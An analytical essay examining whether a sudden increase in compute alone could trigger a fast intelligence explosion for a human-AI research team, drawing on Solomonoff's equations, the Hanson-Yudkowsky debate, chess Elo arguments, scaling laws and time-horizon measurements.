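# Could more computing power alone give a human-machine team a fast intelligence explosion?

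## The claim and its three readings

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen within months or less. In the usual account, one would begin with software, as AI systems write better AI systems, which then write better ones again. A different claim is that a team of people and AI systems could start an explosion just by getting far more compute (the number and speed of the chips it can use), even if nobody gives it better algorithms.

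Suppose ten researchers work with two hundred AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running tests. They share a cluster of 1,000 chips. Over three weeks, their employer connects another 9,000 chips of the same kind. No one joins the team or brings it a new training method. This human-machine team, which still leaves some tasks to people alone, now has ten times its original compute.

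More computing power would surely speed up some of the team's work. Whether this would produce a fast intelligence explosion depends on how much faster the work goes, and for how long. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) offers a yardstick of ten times today's pace, at which a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. A team that held that pace for six months would make five years' worth of progress. A single large improvement followed by a return to the old pace would be welcome, but it would not be an explosion.

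### What the compute is for

AI developers use compute in three ways, and the team would have to divide its new chips among them. Training compute produces new models. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, for instance by training two small models that differ in one respect and comparing them. Inference compute runs existing models, including the agents that act as researchers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate inputs because a shortage of any one can hold back the rest. It cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the other 90% for experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues think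 spending on inference for research is probably still small compared with spending on researchers and experiments.

Writers often use "compute" to mean only one of these. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the paper's model counts only the compute that runs automated researchers, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for experiments or training would stop an explosion.

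These uses of compute can partly replace one another. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, ran the model Opus 5.0 with four different amounts of inference compute. The model's score, which the test expresses as a multiplier on compute, rose with the amount of reasoning. At the highest setting, the model often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment. More chips for thinking can therefore reduce the number needed for testing, though how much is a separate question.

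### Where compute ends and software begins

Software here means everything that improves AI without new or faster chips: algorithms, training data, code and ways of organising research. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. Using ten times as many chips therefore raises effective compute as much as making the software ten times as efficient, which makes it easy to mistake a gain from software for one from hardware, or the reverse.

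Kernels are the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve at most twofold. If an engineer achieved that on the original cluster, the researchers could run twice as many agents, as if they had received another 1,000 chips. But the gain would come from software, so any acceleration that followed from it would not be evidence for the claim about compute.

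Longer reasoning is harder to classify. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts methods for exploiting compute while a model runs, such as the one used in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, as software. That seems right for the method, but the chip-hours it uses are compute. If a team already has the method and just lets its agents think ten times longer, it has changed only its compute.

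Falling prices also make it hard to separate hardware gains from software gains. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of that fall and better software for much of the rest. They also point out that some algorithms help mainly at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when training compute is high than when it is low. A team with more chips may therefore get more out of an algorithm it already has.

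The distinction is old. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that matching the human brain would take between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, and treated software as a separate problem. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought software was a bigger bottleneck than hardware and distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from hardware.

### Three things "by itself" can mean

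The claim that more compute alone would be enough is ambiguous about what else must stay fixed. It could mean that nothing else changes, or that the team receives nothing else from outside but can change a great deal itself. The claim has three readings, each of which is true under different conditions.

On the *fixed-algorithm reading*, more compute is enough even if the algorithms never change. Capability would have to rise very steeply with compute alone, and someone would have to keep supplying chips, because nothing in this reading produces more of them. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. They also include a common estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these trends raise effective compute 12- to 15-fold a year. At that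 rate, a tenfold jump in training compute is a one-time gain equal to ten or eleven months of ordinary progress.

It is also unclear whether extra speed counts as extra intelligence. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a "speed explosion", a rapid rise in computational resources, from a rise in intelligence, and asks whether anyone inside a world that had sped up uniformly would notice. Chalmers likewise does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. The distinction matters less to people outside the sped-up world, for whom a researcher working ten times faster is plainly useful. But if that researcher works on AI, the algorithms will not stay fixed for long.

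On the *research-input reading*, outsiders supply the compute, and the team uses it to run experiments and AI researchers. The AI researchers find better algorithms, which make them more productive, so they find further improvements. In an early version of the first step, Chalmers suggests that emulated human brains, running on faster hardware or in large clusters, might create a machine of greater-than-human intelligence much sooner than people could. For the reading to hold, extra compute has to produce extra research even though the team still has only ten people for the tasks that need people. Each improvement must also speed up research enough that the next comes sooner. If it does not, the team gets a burst of discoveries and then slows down.

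On the *hardware-feedback reading*, the team produces compute as well as using it. Its AI systems might earn money for chips, design better ones, or eventually run the factories that make them. Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop through money and note that it can operate within a single company as well as across a whole economy. In one version, capable AI raises output, output pays for training compute, and training compute makes the AI more capable. This reading could therefore be true in principle even if algorithms stopped improving.

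A fast explosion from compute alone needs each round of compute to bring in more compute than the last, and quickly. Forethought estimates that getting a new chip design into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. Those delays are a serious obstacle to an explosion that is supposed to take months or a few years.

### Exponential and runaway growth

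Strictly, a quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays the same, though people often call any fast growth "exponential". If an exponentially growing quantity doubles every four and a half months now, it will still double that often in five years. In runaway growth, the doubling time shrinks.

The table shows the difference for software efficiency. All three columns start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress. In the runaway column, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They derive the 76% from estimates of the returns to research effort (how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles), assuming that AI does all the research and no other bottleneck appears. The slowing column is purely illustrative.

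| Efficiency, compared with the start | Slowing: each doubling takes a third longer | Exponential: constant doubling time | Runaway: each doubling takes 76% as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 times | 10.5 months | 9 months | 7.9 months |
| 8 times | 18.5 months | 13.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 32 times | 43 months | 22.5 months | 14 months |
| 128 times | 88 months | 31.5 months | 16 months |
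| 512 times | 166 months | 40.5 months | 17.2 months |

After two doublings, the exponential and runaway columns differ by only about a month, which suggests that the two would be hard to tell apart early on. By the ninth doubling, the runaway process needs only about two weeks for each further doubling. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 19 months.

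The claim does not require believing that growth would actually reach infinity in a finite time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and shows why it is hard to achieve even in theory. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If each new model takes three months to train, successive models might bring ever larger gains, so that the doubling time keeps falling, but only finitely many models can appear before any given date. Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a minimum, and considers it plausible that growth would then become exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and eventually level off.

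An explosion in the everyday sense can therefore include a period of runaway growth without being runaway throughout, and it might not need such a period at all. If extra compute cut the doubling time to three weeks in a single step, and the doubling time then stayed constant, a year of today's software progress would take about eight weeks.

The main opposing force is diminishing returns. As a field advances, each improvement tends to take more work than the last, because an idea can be found only once and researchers find the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Returns also diminish when many researchers work at once, since they duplicate one another's efforts. The team with 9,000 new chips may therefore not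 make ten times as many discoveries with ten times as many agents.

### Good's argument, and a neighbouring question

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) considered a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

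Good's argument does not mention a supply of computing power, and "better machines" covers better chips as well as better programs. Good did expect the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but his argument depends mainly on the machine's design ability. Chalmers thinks its weakest point is the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation improves on the last, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. Cunningham and colleagues similarly object to Good's word "unquestionably", because diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop could prevent the explosion. Chip speed is the subject of a separate argument about a "speed explosion", which Ray Solomonoff put into equations in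 1985.

Most recent work addresses a related question, whether software improvements alone could cause an explosion while the stock of compute stays fixed. Tadepalli holds both compute and human labour constant, reasoning that chips are unlikely to be part of the loop on such short timescales, and finds a software-driven explosion in 49% of simulated cases. That figure doesn't measure the effect of adding compute, because it applies to a team that receives no new chips. The team with 9,000 new chips starts with a large increase in the compute that Tadepalli holds constant.

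People confuse the two questions partly because of how the models define AI labour. In the version Ord sets out, AI labour equals compute multiplied by efficiency, so doubling either one doubles the labour, and you can't tell from the total which one doubled. The research-input reading adds to the confusion because it starts with a delivery of chips but then relies on the same software loop as the fixed-compute models. Compute and software also grew together historically, and Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of software progress may include gains that only rising compute made possible. If so, software would improve more slowly with a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests. But Forethought argues that a software loop too weak to cause an explosion wouldn't rule one out, because it could still happen once AI also improved the design and production of chips.

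## Early versions: Engelbart's team and Solomonoff's equations

The idea that a small team could pull ahead by using its computers to improve its computers is much older than AI agents. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the mouse, planned such a team at the Stanford Research Institute. He wanted to start with four to six programmers, who would write programs that help with programming. Each success would therefore make the team better at its own job.

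Engelbart's aim was quite different from just giving people better equipment. In a passage reproduced in *Key Quotes*, he said that most people who considered using computers to aid the intellect pictured only a "one-pass improvement". He wanted a "regenerative interaction", in which better ways of handling symbols improve people's thinking, which in turn helps them devise still better ways.

At a demonstration in San Francisco in 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team did not leave everyone else behind, and two writers later disagreed about why.

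### Why the team did not outrun the world

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the authors' online exchange of 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, imagined a company called UberTool, which spends millions on a set of tools that help improve one another. UberTool keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson knew of nobody who had come closer to trying this than Engelbart, although Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Engelbart saw early and in detail what computers could do, and he had skilled people working on the right problem for years. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at making tools.

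Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use tools. He doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, and he asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission triggers fewer than one further fission on average. If new tools make a team 50% more productive, and the extra productivity leads to tools that add another 10% and then 1%, the team levels off at about 67% more productive than when it started. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had probably overestimated the first step too, because most of the work of writing happens in the writer's head. If dealing with the typewriter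 is only a tenth as much of the work as Engelbart supposed, an expected gain of 20% shrinks to 2%.

The team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a team produces 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% better at producing it, the overall gain is 0.5%. Engelbart's programmers could not improve the chips they bought. Yudkowsky did not think owning a chip factory would have been enough, because the advantage of using computers to make computers was still too small to sustain a chain reaction.

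Hanson objected that several sources of growth can reinforce one another in a loop without the growth accelerating. That objection seems fair. It is easy to say that a team's loop was too weak after the team has failed, but it would be more useful to measure the loop's strength beforehand.

Yudkowsky proposed a test that involves a sudden delivery of compute. Suppose that in 2008 someone had given the engineers at Intel, the chip maker, sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that computing power would then double every seventeen months or so instead of every eighteen, because a shortage of computing power wasn't holding the engineers back. In a second case, the engineers and everyone else in the economy are programs running on the chips, so chips six doublings better would make growth 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky called this case unrealistic, and it requires robots and sensors to speed up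 as well. A human-machine team falls between the two cases. Its agents run on the chips, so a delivery gives it more researchers as well as better equipment, but its people think no faster than before.

### Vinge's human/computer teams

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the use of human-machine teams "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone, because human beings already have the abilities that are hardest to build. He believed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

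Some of his proposals were modest. He wanted displays and controls that would let people use their intuition to guide a computer's search for the best solution to a problem with many dimensions. He suggested letting human/computer teams into chess tournaments, which he thought might do for this kind of research what computer players had done for AI. He also wanted decision-support systems in which the user guides the program instead of just receiving its advice, and office networks that would make a group more effective than its members.

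Vinge thought that these methods depended largely on better hardware. But he said hardware progress could level off if matching the brain took vastly more computing power than most experts believed, because engineers might then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. He also thought that speed was not enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

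Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, had published such a model eight years earlier.

### Solomonoff's model

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, begins his projection some time after a machine can match a human scientist in a few fields, when hardware has become cheap enough to buy such machines in bulk. Training the first machine may be expensive, but its owners can cheaply copy its memory into the next one. From then on, anyone can get more computer scientists by buying more hardware.

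Two quantities change over time. The size of the computer science community, *c*, counts people and machines together and equals 1 at the start. The amount of compute that a dollar buys, *x*, also starts at 1. Spending, *R*, stays constant. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d ln x/dt = A·c

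In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money buys machines. In the second, compute per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would double compute per dollar every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, the next doubling of compute per dollar takes two years.

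To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A·c·x and divide the first by it. The *x* cancels, leaving dc/dx = R/(A·c), or c·dc = (R/A)·dx. Integrating from the starting point, where both quantities equal 1, gives

(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1)

Solving this for R·x and putting the result into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes the growth run away. Once *c* is well above 1, a community twice as large grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The time left before *c* becomes infinite is roughly 2/(A·c), or 11.5 years divided by the size of the community.

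Ord retells the argument with digital researchers who run faster on each new generation of chips. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the next takes one, and speed reaches infinity after four years in total. This version is easier to follow, but it leaves out the spending in Solomonoff's equations, where better chips enlarge the community only if someone buys them.

Solomonoff prints the time to infinity as 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, and Sandberg repeats these figures. They are slightly too long. For values of *R* above A/2, exact integration gives

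T = (2/(A·k))·arctan(k), where k = √(2R/A − 1)

For smaller values, a logarithm replaces the arctangent. The exact times are 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, so the printed ones are off by five to seven weeks, too little to affect the argument. The spending matters surprisingly little. Cutting it to a hundredth makes the wait less than five times as long, because the human researchers keep making compute cheaper in the meantime.

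Solomonoff's example uses R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost 100 billion dollars. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about 100 million by 2025. Spending ten million a year from then on would lead to infinity in about 2036. The table shows the exact solution up to that point.

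| Size of the community (*c*) | Years since the start | Compute per dollar (*x*) | Time for the price of compute to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 870,000 | 1.5 days |

For the first five years, the research programme would look moderately successful. Nearly all the growth comes in the last fourteen months. The total cost is about 110 million dollars, which seems too low for an infinite number of scientists.

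### How much depends on the assumptions

The model adds machines to people as if they were interchangeable. That assumption fails if some research tasks need people. Suppose those tasks prevent the community from working more than ten times as fast as it did at the start, however many machines it buys. The price of compute then halves every 4.8 months at best, and the model no longer reaches infinity in a finite time.

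If machines can do every task and people only add to their work, people do not slow progress. Sandberg describes a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec that adds the work of computers to that of a fixed number of people. In this model, knowledge grows at the human pace for a long time, then roughly exponentially, and finally without limit.

Solomonoff also assumes that each researcher cuts the price of compute by the same percentage every year, however far it has already fallen. But Ord points out that Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) has needed more and more labour and capital to keep going. The infinity comes later if ideas get only slightly harder to find, and never comes if they get harder to find fast enough.

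The assumption that new chips appear without delay seems the least realistic. Between the third and fourth rows of the table, the price of compute falls a hundredfold in about a year, and buyers get each improvement as soon as the researchers make it. A real factory would still be preparing to produce the first of these chips when the researchers had already made several later designs obsolete. Production times would limit the speed of progress long before the infinity.

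Finally, in Solomonoff's equations the spending never stops and the machines never wear out. This matters for a team that receives a single large delivery of compute. Suppose that, with *R* still at 0.1, someone gives the community machines worth nine times its human members. It then starts at *c* = 10 and reaches infinity after 3.4 years instead of 11. The effect is large, but so is the gift, which is worth ninety years of spending at the starting price. If the purchases stop after the gift, *c* stays at 10 and the price of compute keeps halving every 4.8 months. That would be extraordinarily fast, but it is still exponential growth, and a runaway requires continued buying.

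On the other hand, Solomonoff's assumption of constant spending is cautious in one respect, because a community that sold its discoveries could probably afford to spend more each year.

### Solomonoff's doubts and second thoughts

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity either. He wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations stop being valid near them. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the price of compute would keep falling. Past falls had depended on radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He expected new technologies to sustain progress for several more orders of magnitude, but admitted that beyond those "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Even so, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years. In his model, that growth requires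 compute per dollar to rise 8,700-fold, on top of the thousandfold improvement he expected between 1985 and 2025.

Solomonoff added two afterthoughts to the article. He might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of three to ten, which alone would delay the start by six to thirteen years at his rate of progress. But he now thought he had overestimated the hardware needed to match the community by at least as much, because one large machine could be far more productive than many separate minds with the same total capacity. He preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room, because scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, whereas every part of a large machine could have rapid and detailed access to every other part.

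If Solomonoff was right, a team would gain more than tenfold from ten times the compute, provided it had software that could combine the chips into one larger mind. Running more copies of the original program would not do this. But his only evidence for the effect was the comparison with human scientists, and he did not include it in his equations.

### A loop made only of hardware

Solomonoff's model is a very pure form of the hardware-feedback reading. The researchers make compute cheaper, which lets a steady budget buy more researchers. That budget is the only input from outside the loop.

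Sandberg's survey describes a contrasting model by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which computing resources grow exponentially whatever the researchers discover. Knowledge grows faster and faster but does not become infinite at any finite date. Sandberg finds it unclear why greater knowledge would not also bring in more computing resources, and notes that any such feedback would again make knowledge infinite at a finite date. In these two models, a runaway depends on whether the research affects the supply of compute, and exponential growth in compute that is independent of the research is not enough.

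Neither of Solomonoff's equations has a term for better algorithms. He did think software mattered, calling a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and allowing one to fifty years for finding it. But his equations cover only the period after that theory is found, when later machines run the same program as the first on cheaper chips.

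## What unchanged algorithms gain from more compute

In Solomonoff's equations, ten times the hardware counts as ten times as many researchers. But a single program rarely becomes ten times better when it gets ten times the hardware. The fixed-algorithm reading depends on how much the program improves when its developers train a larger model by the same method or run a finished model for longer on each problem.

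### Felten's chess argument

Chess programs have one of the longest performance records, which the computer scientist Edward Felten discussed in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Under the Elo system, the standard measure of chess strength, a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the game points, with a draw counting as half a point. The best programs' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years, by about 50 points a year. Over the same period, computing power and the performance of chess algorithms had both grown exponentially.

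Felten asked what would follow if designing machines were like playing chess. Let *I* be the intelligence of a machine that works on improving itself, and suppose that its speed of improvement depends only on the logarithm of *I*:

dI/dt = k·log I

If logarithms are to base 10 and *k* is 1, a machine with an intelligence of 10 improves by one unit a year, and one with an intelligence of a million improves by six. A hundred-thousandfold gain in intelligence therefore makes progress only six times as fast. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line, whereas in Solomonoff's model growth is runaway.

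Felten found it very plausible that machine design works like chess, though he didn't claim to know this. He thought that people who expect an intelligence explosion should have to explain why it doesn't work that way.

The programs in his graph improved along with the chips, so it doesn't cleanly test what a fixed algorithm gains from more compute. According to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, exponentially more computing power lets an unchanged program search the tree of possible moves only linearly deeper, and its rating seems to rise linearly too, so the straight line holds when only compute changes. But better programs also reached higher ratings with much less hardware. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. With about a fifth of the computing power, a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached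 3,202, so it should have taken about 95% of the points against Deep Blue.

### Is a straight line slow?

The obvious reply to Felten is that a steady gain in Elo is exponential growth in a program's odds against a fixed opponent. An Elo lead of *D* points implies odds of 10<sup>D/400</sup> to 1, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. At 50 points a year, the odds grow tenfold every eight years.

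Felten addressed this objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He agreed that an exponential version of Elo would make the same predictions, and that changing the scale can turn a straight line into an exponential curve or the reverse. He preferred ordinary Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide.

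That seems a weak reason, because evenly spaced classes are convenient for organising tournaments but don't measure how much a stronger player is worth. The same rescaling also changes Felten's conclusion about intelligence. If *I* grows like T log T (with natural logarithms), which is almost a straight line, then for the same machine the exponential of *I* grows like T<sup>T</sup>, whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

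An intelligence explosion depends on how much sooner the next piece of research gets done, and neither Elo nor the odds of winning at chess measures that.

Felten also argued that chess skill has a ceiling, whatever scale is used to measure it, because nobody can play better than perfectly. If a player makes a mistake on 1% of moves and a game lasts fifty moves, the player gets through roughly half of all games without a mistake. Even against a perfect opponent, the player should therefore collect at least a quarter of the points, which corresponds to a rating no more than about 200 points below perfection. Felten cited research that put perfect play at a rating of around 3,600, only about 100 points above his estimate for AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess player. AI research may also have a ceiling, but nobody has located it.

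### Yudkowsky on brains

Yudkowsky examines the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms. He describes the pessimistic case in the same terms as Felten. If an amount of work *w* improves the AI by only log *w*, the next round brings it to log(w + log w). With *w* at 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the AI goes from 3 to 3.001, so it almost stops improving.

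Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and in many important ways people seem to get more than four times as much out of them. He thinks most of the difference between the species lies in how the brains work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. If quadrupling an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have taken much less time. But our ancestors' brains did not have to grow a hundredfold, even to run five million years' worth of improved "algorithms".

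He also argues from the energy use of the human brain, which takes about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let a slightly smaller brain do the same work, and additional neurons were of little use, brains would shrink and the body would use the energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so improvements in how they worked must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. More efficient lamps, for example, can lead people to spend more on lighting.

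If this is right, the value of ten times the compute depends on the algorithm that runs on it. Yudkowsky admits that the argument yields almost no numbers. Among people, brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that. Some people have brains 25% larger than average and are not superintelligent, so that much extra size can't be enough on its own.

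### Scaling laws

Language models provide much better numbers than brains, because developers can train the same design at many sizes. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to such a series, for how a model's error falls as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known one:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The loss, *L*, measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is not perfectly predictable.

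A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.937. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both about 3.2 times larger. The predicted loss then falls to 1.865, which means that the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

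A small improvement in prediction could correspond to a large improvement in what the model can do, so the small drop in loss from a tenfold increase in compute may understate the gain. Elo has the same problem.

### From lower loss to longer tasks

A more practical measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a research non-profit. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains, METR uses 228 software tasks and assigns each a length, the time a professional engineer needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. GPT-4's is about four minutes.

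*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the effect of compute alone using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods are nearly the same but the amount of compute differs. The time horizon rises roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

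The table sets this result beside the loss formula. The two columns of results come from different models, so their combination is only illustrative.

| Training compute | Predicted loss | Time horizon, if it starts at one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 1.937 | 1 hour |
| 10 times | 1.865 | 2.8 hours |
| 100 times | 1.814 | 8.1 hours |
| 1,000 times | 1.778 | 23 hours |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one did, but adds more hours to the time horizon. Someone who looked only at the loss would conclude that scaling was ceasing to help.

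The evidence behind the 0.454 is decent but limited. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, and a single slope fitted them well. For most of the points, they inferred the time horizon from other benchmarks. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The gains level off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest with relatively little data for its size. Correcting for this improved the fit, but a curve that bends downwards still fitted slightly better than a straight line. If the bend is real, each tenfold increase in compute lengthens the horizon by a smaller factor than the last.

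A 50% success rate also leaves a lot out. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* treats the full curve of success against task length as a more complete summary than the single figure. If a model fails at half of its three-hour tasks, someone still has to find out which ones it failed.

### How much of recent progress came from compute

The same slope can be used to estimate how much of the growth in time horizons came from compute and how much from software. Whitfill and colleagues infer that better algorithms have been worth a 3.5-fold increase in compute each year. Tadepalli combines this with 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share is proportional to its logarithm, which is 1.27 for software and 1.50 for compute. Software then accounts for 46% of the growth and compute for 54%. The software share is very uncertain, with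 a range of 31% to 71%.

Other methods give similar results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one index of capability, and Tadepalli estimates from its figures that the software share is 52%. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment in which people used language models for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It attributes 56% of the time saved by better models to compute and 44% to algorithms. But its estimate for compute is imprecise (a p-value of about 0.31), so the measured effect could be due to chance.

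An even split between compute and software seems a reasonable summary, though it may overstate software's share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many algorithmic gains depend on rising compute.

If algorithms had stopped improving while training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the time horizon would double about once a year, given a slope of 0.454. According to METR's figures, the actual doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days from 2023 onwards. Progress without better algorithms would therefore be much slower than people are used to, but still exponential.

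A single delivery of chips seems to offer much less. If the team uses its tenfold increase in compute to train a larger model by the old method, the 2.8-fold gain in time horizon equals about six and a half months of progress at the pace since 2023. An explosion that fits five years of progress into six months would take far more compute. Five years of progress corresponds to about 1.5 million times the training compute at the slower pace of 2019–2025, and nearly two billion times at the pace since 2023. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, but the estimated slope between compute and time horizon would have to be very wrong for any plausible delivery to be enough.

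### Letting a finished model think longer

Training a large model takes months, but a team can give its existing agents more time to think as soon as the chips arrive. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested how much this helps. Working mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than most published tests allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window filled up, and could revise and resubmit their answers. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was right.

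The table gives the average gain from the largest budget that testers typically use to the largest that McFadyen and colleagues tried.

| Test | Increase in tokens per attempt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
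| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (difficult medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the software tests are small partly because the comparison starts from a large budget, since testers already allow models millions of tokens for such work. That does not explain the HealthBench result, where a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The large gain on FrontierMath came from only twelve problems and varied widely between models.

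How much a model gains from longer thinking depends on how good the model is. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at relatively small thinking budgets, while most of the newer ones kept improving. With large budgets, newer models also solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. So a team that keeps its old model will tend to reach a plateau, and it may need a better model to get past it.

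On some tests, trying again helped much more when the models learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points with that feedback and only 9.3 without it. Researchers working on an open problem usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right, and the experiment also uses compute.

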